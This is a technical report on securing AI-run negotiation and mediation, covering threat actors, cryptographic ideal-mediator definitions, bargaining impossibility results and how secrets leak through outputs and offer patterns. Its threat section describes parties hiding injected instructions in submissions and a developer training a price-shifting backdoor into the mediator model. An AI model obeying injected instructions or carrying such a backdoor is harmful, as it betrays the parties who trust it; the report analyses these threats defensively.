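# Security requirements for AI-run negotiation and mediation when the stakes are high

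## What an AI mediator does and who could cheat

An AI mediator is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that takes confidential positions from several parties to a negotiation and looks for terms they would all accept. It cannot impose those terms. Human mediators have long done this work in company sales, labour disputes and peace talks, and parties tell them secrets because they trust the mediator or the institution behind them. The basis for that trust is less clear with software. A party that types its true limit into somebody else's computer wants the limit kept secret (confidentiality), wants nobody to manipulate the resulting proposal (integrity), and wants to check both without relying on anyone's word (verifiability).

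An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, issues a decision that binds the parties. A party may send a delegate, an AI agent that negotiates for that party alone. That party is the delegate's principal. The operator is whoever runs the computers that host the mediator.

Because a mediator only proposes terms, the parties can always refuse a crooked proposal, but this protects them only partly. A party that walks out cannot take back what it has already disclosed, and a party may accept a mildly crooked proposal because it is still better than no deal.

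### A company for sale

Suppose a company's owner values keeping it at $80 million, and a potential buyer could build a similar business for $95 million. A party's outside option is what it would do if the talks failed. Negotiation scholars call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It determines the party's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, which is $80 million for the seller and $95 million for the buyer. The range between those prices is the zone of possible agreement, and a deal anywhere in it creates $15 million of gain for the two sides to divide.

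In ordinary haggling, neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to lie about their own. Eidenmüller (2024) points out in *Game Over* that a negotiator who invents a good alternative gains an advantage if the other side believes it. The seller might invent a rival bid of $90 million so that the bargaining starts there instead of at $80 million. But the buyer may also be inventing a comparable company for sale at $85 million. The two stories then leave no overlap, so the talks fail and the parties lose $15 million of real gain.

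With a mediator, the seller reports $80 million, the buyer reports $95 million, and neither tells the other. The mediator finds the overlap and proposes a price. The simplest rule is to propose the midpoint, $87.5 million, which leaves each side $7.5 million better off than its outside option. This rule is crude, but it makes the gains from cheating easy to calculate.

A real sale also involves payment dates, warranties, staff contracts and many other terms, and much of AI's appeal is that it could handle them together. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* describes an AI "black box" that would take in each side's interests without revealing either side's limits to the other, and could weigh far more issues at once than people can.

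### Forethought's sketch

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, describes a fuller design. Each party tells its delegate openly what it wants. The delegate reads the background documents, asks the party about anything unclear, chooses a strategy, and returns with a proposal and an analysis of what it would take to get more. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, which can receive private information from one side without leaking it to the other and which searches for deals that all sides would think well of. Its developers would train it to seek fair outcomes and to ensure that parties gain as little as possible by lying to it. Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes do better by misreporting its position.

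For ordinary use, a trusted third party would run the mediator. At higher stakes, Forethought suggests it should "perhaps" be "cryptographically secure with transparent code", so that the parties would rely on mathematics and code they can read, and much less on a person's honesty. Forethought does not elaborate on that phrase, and it says, "The kind of security needed for high-stakes applications isn't possible today." It recommends starting with low-stakes cases, such as the office thermostat. It also warns that confidential coordination tools would be as useful to a price-fixing ring or a coup plot as to honest rivals, which matters when the parties are competitors in the same industry.

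### What exists in 2026

Products already on sale do parts of this work, mostly as arbitrators in disputes over modest sums. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes between two parties who agree to argue only in writing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The software summarises the claims and evidence, the parties correct the summaries, and the software then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier awards and cites cost savings of roughly 35 to 45 percent in early tests. The law firm Dechert's client note *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association itself considers the tool "not suitable"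 for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) has launched aiADR, which decides small-dollar disputes and has a human arbitrator check the reasoning before the award is issued.

There is less to report on mediation and facilitation. Plentisoft's *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026) advertises a service for businesses, customers and AI agents to settle disputes by mutual agreement. Forethought points to a facilitation service named Chord and the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024 that drafts statements a divided group can endorse.

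Delegates have a longer record. Eidenmüller reports that Walmart began using a chatbot from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. The chatbot offered fixed menus of terms, 64 percent of the participating suppliers agreed, and Walmart saved 1.5 percent on average. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, with no human intervention once the bargaining began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

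The arbitration services ask their users to trust an institution. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page tells parties that they will not see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, and bases its claim to fairness on human review, internal oversight and a century's reputation. ADR Chambers describes aiADR as confidential and secure. Such assurances are probably enough for an unpaid invoice, but a buyer with $95 million to spend, or a government, would want something it could check.

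### The parts of a mediator, and two tools for checking them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. People cannot work out how a model will behave by reading its weights the way they would read a contract. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some developers publish their weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, while others keep the weights private and offer access only through an interface they control. If the weights are published, each party can at least keep its own copy of the mediator's model and know that the developer cannot replace it without their knowledge.

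The prompt is the text the model receives when it runs. A mediator's prompt would contain the operator's instructions ("propose a price both sides would accept; reveal neither limit") followed by whatever the parties submit. The model processes all of this as one stream of text, so a party can hide an instruction in its submission and the model may follow it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Ordinary software around the model collects submissions, assembles the prompt and sends out the proposal.

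Parties can use a hash function to check whether they all have the same weights, prompt and software. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. So two parties can compare 64 characters over the telephone instead of the files themselves. But a hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Anyone who sees the hash of the seller's "80 million" can hash every round figure up to 200 million and look for the match.

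To sign files digitally, a signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made with the private key for exactly that file, and the check fails if even one character has been changed. The check does not establish whether the file's contents are true, and a thief who copies the private key can sign as convincingly as its owner.

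### Who could cheat, and for what

The parties have the most obvious motive to cheat. A buyer who learns that the seller's floor is $80 million can report a limit of $81 million instead of $95 million, which lowers the midpoint from $87.5 million to $80.5 million and saves the buyer $7 million. Similarly, a seller who learns the buyer's limit can overstate its floor. Eidenmüller cites work in contract and game theory in which the better-informed side captures almost all of the gain from a deal. A party can also hide injected instructions in its documents, or join the talks as a buyer only to find out what price a competitor would accept.

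Without safeguards, the operator of the machine can read both limits from memory, copy them, and change the prompt between negotiations. It could tell the buyer the seller's floor in exchange for a share of the $7 million. It could take a bribe from the seller and propose $93 million, which a buyer with a limit of $95 million would still accept. If the company's shares trade publicly, the operator could buy some before the announcement. A single dishonest administrator could do any of this without their employer's knowledge.

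The model's developer could rig the sale without ever seeing it, by training in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. A certain phrase in a submission could then shift the price. A 1% shift on the $87.5 million sale is worth $875,000, and across a hundred such sales, $87.5 million. The victims might well not notice. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model as their delegate. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through the stronger model and $38 through the weaker one, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Those were small sums among colleagues, and advisers on a merger would look harder, but they too would see only one proposal. When AI companies negotiate with each other, the mediator's developer may be one of the parties or a rival of all of them.

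The hardware maker matters most if the mediator runs in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The parties rely on the chip's signed statement about what it is running, and whoever controls the signing keys could pass off a different program as the agreed one. A thief who steals the keys or a government that demands them is a likelier danger than the chip company itself, which would be risking its whole business for a share of one sale.

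An outsider who breaks into the operator's computers can take anything the operator could, has no contract or reputation to lose, and can also threaten to publish what they find.

A state may want to learn the terms of a merger in its arms or chip industry, or the other side's fallback position in a treaty negotiation. Its intelligence services can try to break into the system, and it can often compel an operator, developer or hardware maker on its territory to help. A system that withstands each of these actors alone may still fail when two of them, such as a buyer and an administrator, work together.

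### When the stakes are high

Whether such cheating is worth worrying about depends on what it pays. Let *G* be what a cheat would gain from a successful attack on the mediator, *p* the chance of success, and *C* the full cost of the attempt, including the expected penalty for getting caught. The attack pays when

*pG* > *C*.

A negotiation is high-stakes for a given mediator when this holds for at least one of the possible cheats. Whether it is high-stakes therefore depends on the system as well as the sum. A server that is adequate for trading used bicycles is inadequate for selling a company, even if its software hasn't changed.

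In the example, *G* is about $7 million for the buyer, but there is only a partial figure for *C*. AISI priced one long attack run by an AI agent on a simulated network at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the only cost were $85 a run, the attack would be profitable on average if more than about one run in 82,000 succeeded. But that price leaves out skilled staff, the risk of prison, and the cost of gaining access to the network, which the attacker already has when AISI's simulations start.

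AI agents became capable of breaking into computer networks in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI says it cannot tell from these results how such models would perform against well-defended systems.

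The falling cost of attack also raises the cost of defence. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from AISI's April results that a defender must spend more on finding the holes in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them. An operator whose mediator holds secrets worth $7 million therefore has to budget against attackers who could rationally spend millions. For a treaty, nobody can put a dollar figure on *G*, which is whatever a government would give to know the other side's fallback position. *C* drops sharply if that government can order the company operating the mediator to cooperate.

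## What a perfect mediator would guarantee, and what it could not

Cryptographers usually define security for a joint computation among people who distrust one another by comparing the real system with an imaginary ideal mediator. This mediator is an incorruptible third party that receives each party's secret through a private channel, computes the agreed result, gives each party its part of that result and does nothing else. The real system is secure if an attacker can gain nothing against it that the same attacker could not also gain against the ideal mediator.

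Suppose *n* parties hold private inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and agree on a function *F*, and the mediator computes *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). In the company sale, *x*₁ is the seller's report of $80 million and *x*₂ is the buyer's report of $95 million. Under *F*, the mediator proposes the midpoint if *x*₂ is at least as large as *x*₁, and otherwise announces that there is no deal. An attacker who controls the buyer can only choose which number to submit, or stay away. The definition requires that for every attack on the real system there is an attack on the ideal mediator whose results nobody could practically tell apart from those of the real attack. An attacker who controls the buyer in a secure real system can therefore achieve only what choosing a number or staying away would achieve with the ideal mediator.

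Requiring only secrecy and correct arithmetic would leave a gap. Suppose the parties submit encrypted figures, and the encryption lets anyone add one to an encrypted number without decrypting it, as some schemes do. The buyer intercepts the seller's encrypted 80, turns it into an encrypted 81, and submits that as its own bid. The midpoint is now $80.5 million, which saves the buyer $7 million, even though the buyer decrypted nothing and the mediator applied the right rule to the figures it received. The ideal mediator prevents this attack because the buyer has to choose its number before it sees anything that depends on the seller's.

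### The guarantees, one at a time

The ideal mediator protects confidentiality by sending each party only its output. In a secure system, therefore, no party learns more about another's input than it could work out from its own input and the agreed output. Those can still reveal the other party's input exactly. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who reported $95 million and sees a price of $87.5 million can calculate that the seller reported $80 million. The ideal mediator sends the operator no output, so the operator should learn nothing about either limit.

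Integrity means that the result comes only from applying the agreed procedure to the parties' real submissions. An operator who takes a bribe and proposes $93 million violates integrity. So does the buyer with the scrambled 81, because it derived its submission from the seller's.

Real mediators cannot be assumed incorruptible, so the parties need verifiability, meaning that each can check confidentiality and integrity for itself. Without it, even a perfectly discreet and honest system could be useless to rivals, because they could not tell it from a corrupt one.

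A negotiation also needs fairness, in the narrow technical sense that no party can get the result and then block the others from getting it. A buyer who saw the $87.5 million first and cut the connection would know the seller's limit, while the seller would know nothing. Some protocols guarantee everyone a result if fewer than half the participants are dishonest. A two-party negotiation fails that condition if either party is dishonest, and cryptographers have proved that two parties exchanging messages cannot even toss a coin with complete fairness. Many protocols therefore offer a weaker guarantee, which allows a dishonest party to learn its output and then stop the others from learning theirs. A mediator on a separate machine could release both results at the same moment, but the parties would then depend on its operator not to withhold one.

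All of these guarantees depend on an assumption about how the attacker behaves. A "semi-honest" attacker follows the procedure but tries to learn from everything it sees, like an administrator who reads the logs. A "malicious" attacker may break the procedure in any way. Between them is the "covert" attacker, who will cheat but fears getting caught. Against this attacker, a protocol guarantees only that it will detect cheating with some chosen probability. That weaker guarantee suits commercial negotiations fairly well. If a protocol catches half of all attempts and a caught cheat gains nothing, then the buyer who stands to make $7 million by cheating loses on average once the penalty exceeds $7 million. The guarantee is less suitable for treaties, because a state that gets caught may face no serious penalty.

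### Doing without the mediator

Szabo (1997), in *The God Protocols*, described the ideal mediator as a deity on everybody's side who receives all the parties' inputs and keeps them secret. He argued that cryptographers had found a substitute in secure multi-party computation, which lets the parties jointly compute a result by exchanging messages, without showing one another their inputs. Szabo compared it to a shared spreadsheet in which participants can see their own cells and the output cell, but not one another's cells. One of his examples, "blind bargaining", would allow the company sale to be negotiated without a mediator. The shared program checks whether Alice's bid exceeds Bob's asking price and, if it does, sets a price by a rule such as splitting the difference.

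In theory this works for any function a computer can evaluate, though it is very slow for large computations. Szabo concluded that the parties could in principle negotiate directly any contract they could negotiate through a trusted intermediary. He thought two kinds of difficulty would remain. Some problems are hard even with a trusted intermediary, and the negotiating rules and contract terms must be written precisely enough for a computer to follow. Both difficulties matter a great deal for AI mediators.

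Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, carried the idea into game theory, where a mediator can improve the outcome simply by giving private advice. Their example is the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to yield or to dare, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
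| **Dare** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without help, the only even-handed equilibrium has both players choosing at random, and each gets 2½ on average. A public coin toss to decide who dares raises that to 3. A mediator can raise it to 3⅓ by picking one of three combinations with equal probability (both yield, or one of the two players dares) and privately telling each player only its own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so it gets 5 by obeying. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so it would average 2½ with either move and gains nothing by disobeying.

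The arrangement works only if each player's advice is kept secret from the other. If a player told to yield learned that the other had also been told to yield, it would dare instead and get a payoff of 5 rather than 4.

To remove the mediator, Dodis and colleagues had the two players draw the advice themselves. Alice encrypts the three pairs of moves, shuffles them and sends Bob the list. Bob cannot read the list and picks a pair at random. He re-scrambles Alice's half so that she cannot recognise which pair it came from, adds a secret random number to his own half, and returns both. Alice decrypts her half to get her move. She also decrypts Bob's half, but sees only his move disguised by the random number. She sends this back to Bob, who subtracts the number to get his move. To stop either player from cheating, each step includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the player followed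 the rules and reveals nothing else.

A player can still quit halfway. Dodis and colleagues deter this with a punishment. If Bob cheats or quits, Alice dares, and Bob's best response is to yield and get 1. In Chicken that threat is believable, because daring is also Alice's best move against someone who yields. In other games the punishment also hurts the punisher, so a cheat may bet that the punisher won't carry it out. Game theorists call this an empty threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a variant that avoids the problem for some games. But in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show that for certain two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

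The same weakness would show up in the company sale. A seller may threaten to walk away from any buyer it catches cheating. If it catches one, and the rigged price is $80.5 million, walking away costs the seller half a million dollars. A buyer who doubts that the seller would give up that money has little reason not to cheat. So it is better to prevent cheating than to rely on the victim to punish it.

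### A model in place of a formula

Everything so far has assumed that the parties can write down *F*, as they can for a midpoint. They can't do this for a merger agreement that trades payment dates against warranties and staff contracts, where the instruction is something like "find terms that both boards would accept". *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a capable AI model act as the trusted third party for such problems, an arrangement it calls a trusted capable model environment.

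In an old puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. To solve it with an AI model, they agree on four things: the model; a prompt telling it to answer "first" if the first millionaire's figure is larger and "second" otherwise; inputs limited to whole numbers of a fixed size; and outputs limited to those two words. Each then submits a figure. Whatever the model generates, only one of the two words can come out.

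The arrangement has to meet three conditions. Statelessness means that the model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it cannot leak a secret later or treat a party differently because of earlier dealings. Information flow control means that the routes by which data enter and leave are fixed, and that users can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it can do the task and is aligned with what the parties expect of it. One imagined example is a chip with the model built into its circuits. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, let it answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and wipe its memory by switching off the power.

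When the proposal appeared, a reader of Schneier's blog remarked that a trivial program could compare two fortunes without a language model. The researchers who proposed it agree that cryptography suits this case better, but their more serious examples have inputs that no formula fits. In one, rival research groups submit descriptions of their current projects and receive a single yes or no on whether they are competing. Deciding whether two paragraphs describe the same research question takes judgement.

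The paper's one experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model even then, was right only 35 percent of the time when it checked whether a colouring of a network was valid. But it more often succeeded in writing a correct program to do the checking, and that lesson still applies. A mediator for the company sale should use the model to read the documents and ordinary code, which the parties can check, to calculate the price.

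Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and therefore weaker than those of cryptography. Human language is imprecise, so there may be no way to map the task the parties have in mind onto an exact function *F*. But the definition of security compares a real system with an ideal mediator that computes *F*. Without an *F*, the correct output is undefined, so nobody can prove that the system produced it.

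One way out is to define *F* as whatever this particular model produces with these weights, this prompt and these settings. Then "the result is *F* of our submissions" is a precise claim that the parties could hope to verify, but it no longer gives them much assurance that the proposal is good. A model with a backdoor that shifts the price by 1 percent still computes its own *F* perfectly. So even if the parties can prove that the agreed model ran on their inputs, they still need to know whether it looks for good terms and favours nobody, which is what they care about most. For that they have to rely on testing, and on the vetting for backdoors that Shumailov and colleagues assume has already happened.

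### Why honest people would still lie to it

Suppose a perfect mediator handles the company sale. It leaks nothing, nobody can bribe it, and both sides can confirm that. The buyer still has a reason to report less than $95 million, and the seller a reason to report more than $80 million, because under the midpoint rule every dollar of misreporting moves the price by fifty cents.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule gets rid of this problem in general. They consider one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw from some range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Then no mechanism can do all of the following:

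- produce a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's;
- make honesty each side's best policy when the other side is honest;
- leave each side, whatever its value, no worse off on average for taking part;
- run without money from outside.

This applies to a mediator who talks with both sides for a week as well as to one who collects sealed reports. For any bargaining procedure in which both sides play their best strategies, however elaborate, one could build a mediator that asks each side for its true value, works out what that side would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by deviating from its original strategy, which was already its best. Every such procedure therefore has an honest-report equivalent with the same outcomes, so a proof about honest-report mechanisms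 covers them all. Economists call this the revelation principle. Forethought's concession about misreporting rests on results of this kind.

To measure this loss, suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Whenever the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price, the mediator sets the price halfway between them. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, the seller asks for ⅔*c* + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔*v* + 1/12.

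The buyer's side is easy to check. The seller's asking prices spread evenly from ¼ to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* slightly, it picks up a few extra trades, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half of the increase on every trade that it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to *b* − ¼. The best bid balances the two:

*v* − *b* = ½(*b* − ¼), which gives *b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12.

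The same reasoning gives the seller's formula. A trade happens when ⅔*v* + 1/12 is at least ⅔*c* + ¼, that is, when

*v* − *c* ≥ ¼.

So every deal worth less than 1/4 fails. These are 7 in every 16 of the deals that ought to happen, though they are the least valuable ones. Averaged over all pairs of values, the possible gain from trade is 1/6, and the parties realise 9/64, or about 84 percent of it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that for these values no other voluntary procedure does better without a subsidy. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile trade to go ahead would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the entire possible gain from trade.

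Suppose each side believes the other's value could be anywhere from $50 million to $150 million. The threshold is then $25 million. The seller, whose true floor is $80 million, reports $95 million. The buyer, whose true limit is $95 million, reports about $88.3 million. The perfect mediator correctly announces that there is no deal, and the parties miss a $15 million gain even though no one has breached the system's security.

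Efficient trade is sometimes possible when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case with only a few possible values (the seller's is 1 or 4, the buyer's 0 or 3) in which a fixed price of 2 works perfectly. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) finds that efficient trade can also become possible without the assumption that a person's utility is simply the value of the object plus money. Real people also may not play equilibrium strategies, particularly in a game they have never tried. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that if the mediator needs honest reports, the impossibility still holds for traders who reason only a step or two ahead about what the other will do.

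Crawford finds that if the designer cannot tell how many steps ahead each trader reasons, the best mechanism that still rewards honesty is a posted price. The mediator sets a price without regard to the parties' limits, and each side accepts or rejects it. Lying can't help, since neither answer changes the price. With values between 0 and 1 and a posted price of ½, this captures 75 percent of the possible gains. Giving up nine percentage points for a rule that nobody can manipulate might be worthwhile when the parties distrust each other and the stakes are high.

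A mediator could also reduce the uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the mediator has only the parties' word for their values, but an AI mediator might read audited accounts or bank-signed financing letters under the same confidentiality. If such documents narrowed both ranges to between $75 million and $100 million, and each side knew it, the threshold would fall to $6.25 million and the sale would go through at $87.5 million. Reading documents seems to me more promising here than designing clever bargaining rules.

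Recent experiments with AI delegates are consistent with this, although they don't test it cleanly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five leading models took part in 15,000 negotiations with private price limits and no mediator. The model that won the largest share of the gains also had the highest rate of deals. It opened far from its limit and conceded gradually. Even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. Some of that is the strategic loss the theorem predicts, but models also made plain mistakes, such as accepting prices worse than their own limits, and the totals don't separate the two. The results still suggest that a party sending a capable delegate to a mediator should expect the other side's delegate to exaggerate.

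### Human mediators meet no such standard

Parties confide in investment bankers and retired judges even though none of them can prove that they told nobody the lowest price the seller would accept. One could reasonably ask why software should have to meet a standard that people never have.

Human mediators are worse than AI ones in some respects. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier notes that a person who compares two people's incomes for them learns both. With an AI, the parties could audit the processing and delete the model afterwards. They could also test it in their own laboratory beforehand as often as they liked, which no human judge would accept. In March 2025 he called the idea "mostly science fiction", but the advantages he describes are real if someone can deliver them.

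The parties' main protection against a human mediator is how much the mediator would lose by betraying them. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, argued that a designer who assumes a trusted third party creates a security hole that something else must plug. For a human mediator, a career, professional rules and the threat of a lawsuit do this by keeping *C* high in the inequality *pG* > *C*. A model has no career to lose, and although its operator does, an outsider who copies the operator's memory has no such career at stake.

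Software can also raise the other side of the inequality, the attacker's gain *G*. If the mediator's weights are public, an attacker can rehearse a deception ten thousand times at home, which nobody can do with the judge who will hear their case. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of open models. Schneier counts unlimited testing in AI's favour, but attackers can use it too. A trick that works on one copy of the model will probably work on every other copy, so *G* can be the takings from a hundred sales instead of one.

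The objection is therefore a good one for modest disputes. There, an AI mediator should be compared with whatever human help the parties could afford, and a system that leaks somewhat less is an improvement even if nobody can prove anything about it. But two governments negotiating a treaty should choose an experienced diplomat over a model they cannot verify, because the diplomat at least has something to lose.

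## Confidentiality of what the parties tell the mediator

Even if nobody breaks into the mediator, the seller's minimum can reach the buyer in four ways. The buyer may calculate it from the proposed price. The mediator may hint at it in a message. The buyer may infer it from behaviour, such as the timing of offers and the size of each concession. Or the minimum may stay in a log or a saved memory and turn up in a later conversation. Encrypting the parties' submissions does not prevent the first three.

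### What the answer gives away

In the company sale, the midpoint rule sets the price at *p* = ½(*s* + *b*), where *s* is the seller's report and *b* the buyer's. The buyer knows its own report and sees the price, so it can solve for the seller's:

*s* = 2*p* − *b* = 175 − 95 = 80.

The seller can do the same sum and get 95.

This matters mainly because the mediator's price of $87.5 million is only a proposal. The buyer can reject it and offer $80.5 million directly, knowing that the seller would do better to accept than to walk away. The leak helps a party that lies most of all. A buyer who reports $85 million instead of $95 million sees a proposed price of $82.5 million and can still calculate the seller's $80 million, while the seller calculates $85 million and never learns that the buyer would pay $10 million more.

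Withholding the price doesn't solve the problem if the buyer can ask more than once. Suppose the mediator answers only "deal" or "no deal", and the buyer knows that the seller's minimum is a whole number of millions from 1 to 128. The buyer reports a limit in the middle of the range, and each answer rules out half of what remains:

| Buyer's reported limit ($m) | Answer | Seller's minimum lies in | Values left |
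|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | no deal | 65–128 | 64 |
| 96 | deal | 65–96 | 32 |
| 80 | deal | 65–80 | 16 |
| 72 | no deal | 73–80 | 8 |
| 76 | no deal | 77–80 | 4 |
| 78 | no deal | 79–80 | 2 |
| 79 | no deal | 80 | 1 |

Seven questions are enough because 2⁷ = 128. Even to find the minimum to the nearest thousand dollars, the buyer would need only 17 questions.

### What it costs to say less

The simplest remedy is to let each party submit once. From a single "deal" or "no deal", the buyer can rule out only about half the possible values. But the parties then get no second chance if both exaggerate and miss a worthwhile deal.

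Allowing three questions would give the parties room to reconsider and would still leave a prying buyer with 16 possible values for the seller's minimum. The limit has to cover all questions about that minimum, whoever asks them, or the buyer could use shell companies to ask more. The drawback is that the first bidder may use up the questions before a genuine second bidder arrives.

The parties could instead agree beforehand that a "deal" result binds them. A buyer who tried $96 million in the search above would have bought the company. This discourages probing, but it turns the mediator into an arbitrator, and both boards would have to commit before seeing the terms.

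Coarser outputs also help. If the mediator rounds the midpoint to the nearest $10 million, it proposes $90 million, and the buyer learns only that the seller's minimum is between $75 million and $90 million. But rounding prevents some narrow deals. If the seller's minimum is $83 million and the buyer's maximum is $88 million, no multiple of $10 million suits both. If the limits are equally likely to fall anywhere, rounding prevents half of the deals in which they are $5 million apart, but none in which they are $10 million or more apart. Crawford's posted price reveals even less. If both sides accept $87.5 million, the buyer learns only that the seller's minimum is no higher than that. But a posted price loses more of the possible gains than the midpoint rule does.

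The last remedy is to add noise. Differential privacy, a standard that statisticians use for publishing data about individuals, limits how far any output can depend on a secret. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it with parameter *ε* if, for any two neighbouring secrets *θ* and *θ*′ and any set *S* of outputs,

Pr[*M*(*θ*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*θ*′) ∈ *S*].

The designer decides how far apart two secrets can be and still count as neighbours. With a small *ε*, an observer can hardly tell neighbouring secrets apart.

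If the mediator gives the true answer three times in four and the opposite answer otherwise, "deal" is at most three times as likely under one minimum as under any other, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1. A buyer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the minimum was below some figure would raise that to at most 75 percent after one answer. But a quarter of the good deals now get the answer "no deal". In the company sale, that destroys $3.75 million of gain on average to guard against a trick that would move $7 million from one side to the other. The buyer can also reduce the effect of the noise by repeating the question. If it asks three times and the mediator draws fresh noise each time, the majority answer is right 84 percent of the time. Noise therefore needs a limit on questions as well, and for a single large sale, that limit and a coarser output seem better than adding noise.

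Negotiators don't always do worse with less information. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had AI delegates built on ten leading models bargain over one item. In one condition the delegates learned only whether a mutually acceptable price existed, and in another they learned both sides' exact limits. With six messages allowed, seven models scored higher with exact limits and three scored lower. The score rewards both reaching agreement and splitting the gain evenly. Grok 4.7, from xAI, did far worse with exact limits. Its delegates always agreed, up from 80 percent of the time, but their agreements scored 0.17 on average instead of 0.89. A split that scores 0.17 gives one side about 96 percent of the gain.

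### What offers and timing give away

When delegates haggle in rounds, or a mediator carries offers back and forth, the other side can study the pattern of offers and responses. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking increases suggest a limit near $3,000, even if cryptography perfectly protects the budget figure. Response times, the number of rounds, and the size and pattern of concessions can all reveal a limit.

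Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with secret limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Three standard prediction programs, trained on earlier negotiations, estimated the limit to within about $300 in 82 to 83 percent of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10 percent of the time. Rani then added random noise to the offers, most of it in the early rounds, and the programs' success rate fell to between 33 and 40 percent. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0 to 90.4 percent and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long.

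Those figures probably overstate how much an ordinary negotiator leaks, because the simulated delegate follows a fixed curve that ends exactly at its secret limit, and a sensible bargainer would not do that. They may also overstate the protection, because the attackers only watched, whereas a real buyer would choose its offers to draw out informative replies. The mathematical guarantee is very weak. Under Rani's own formula and settings, *ε* for a three-round negotiation is at least 28, so the guarantee allows an offer sequence to be more than a trillion times as likely under one limit as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total *ε* may be large and relies instead on the measured drop in the attackers' success.

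The negotiation system in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) has much stronger cryptography but the same weakness. It keeps each party's data on that party's own phone or laptop. The two devices first run a secure two-party computation that reveals only whether the parties' acceptable price ranges overlap. The delegates then exchange offers, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies within the sender's secret range. Once the offers are close enough, the system settles on the midpoint. In tests on insurance and procurement, 87 percent of negotiations succeeded. Roy and Singh report that the system exposed 14 bits of private information, compared with 256 for a cloud version.

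But that measure counts only what the cryptography exposes. Roy and Singh concede that someone who watches the negotiation may infer how close a party is to its limit, and they leave randomised concessions and timing to future work. The proofs may even help the observer. A seller's offer of $90 million could ordinarily be a bluff, but if it comes with a valid proof, the seller's minimum can be no higher than $90 million. The opening check also returns "deal" or "no deal", so if a buyer could restart it with a new limit each time, the seven-step search would work without breaking any encryption.

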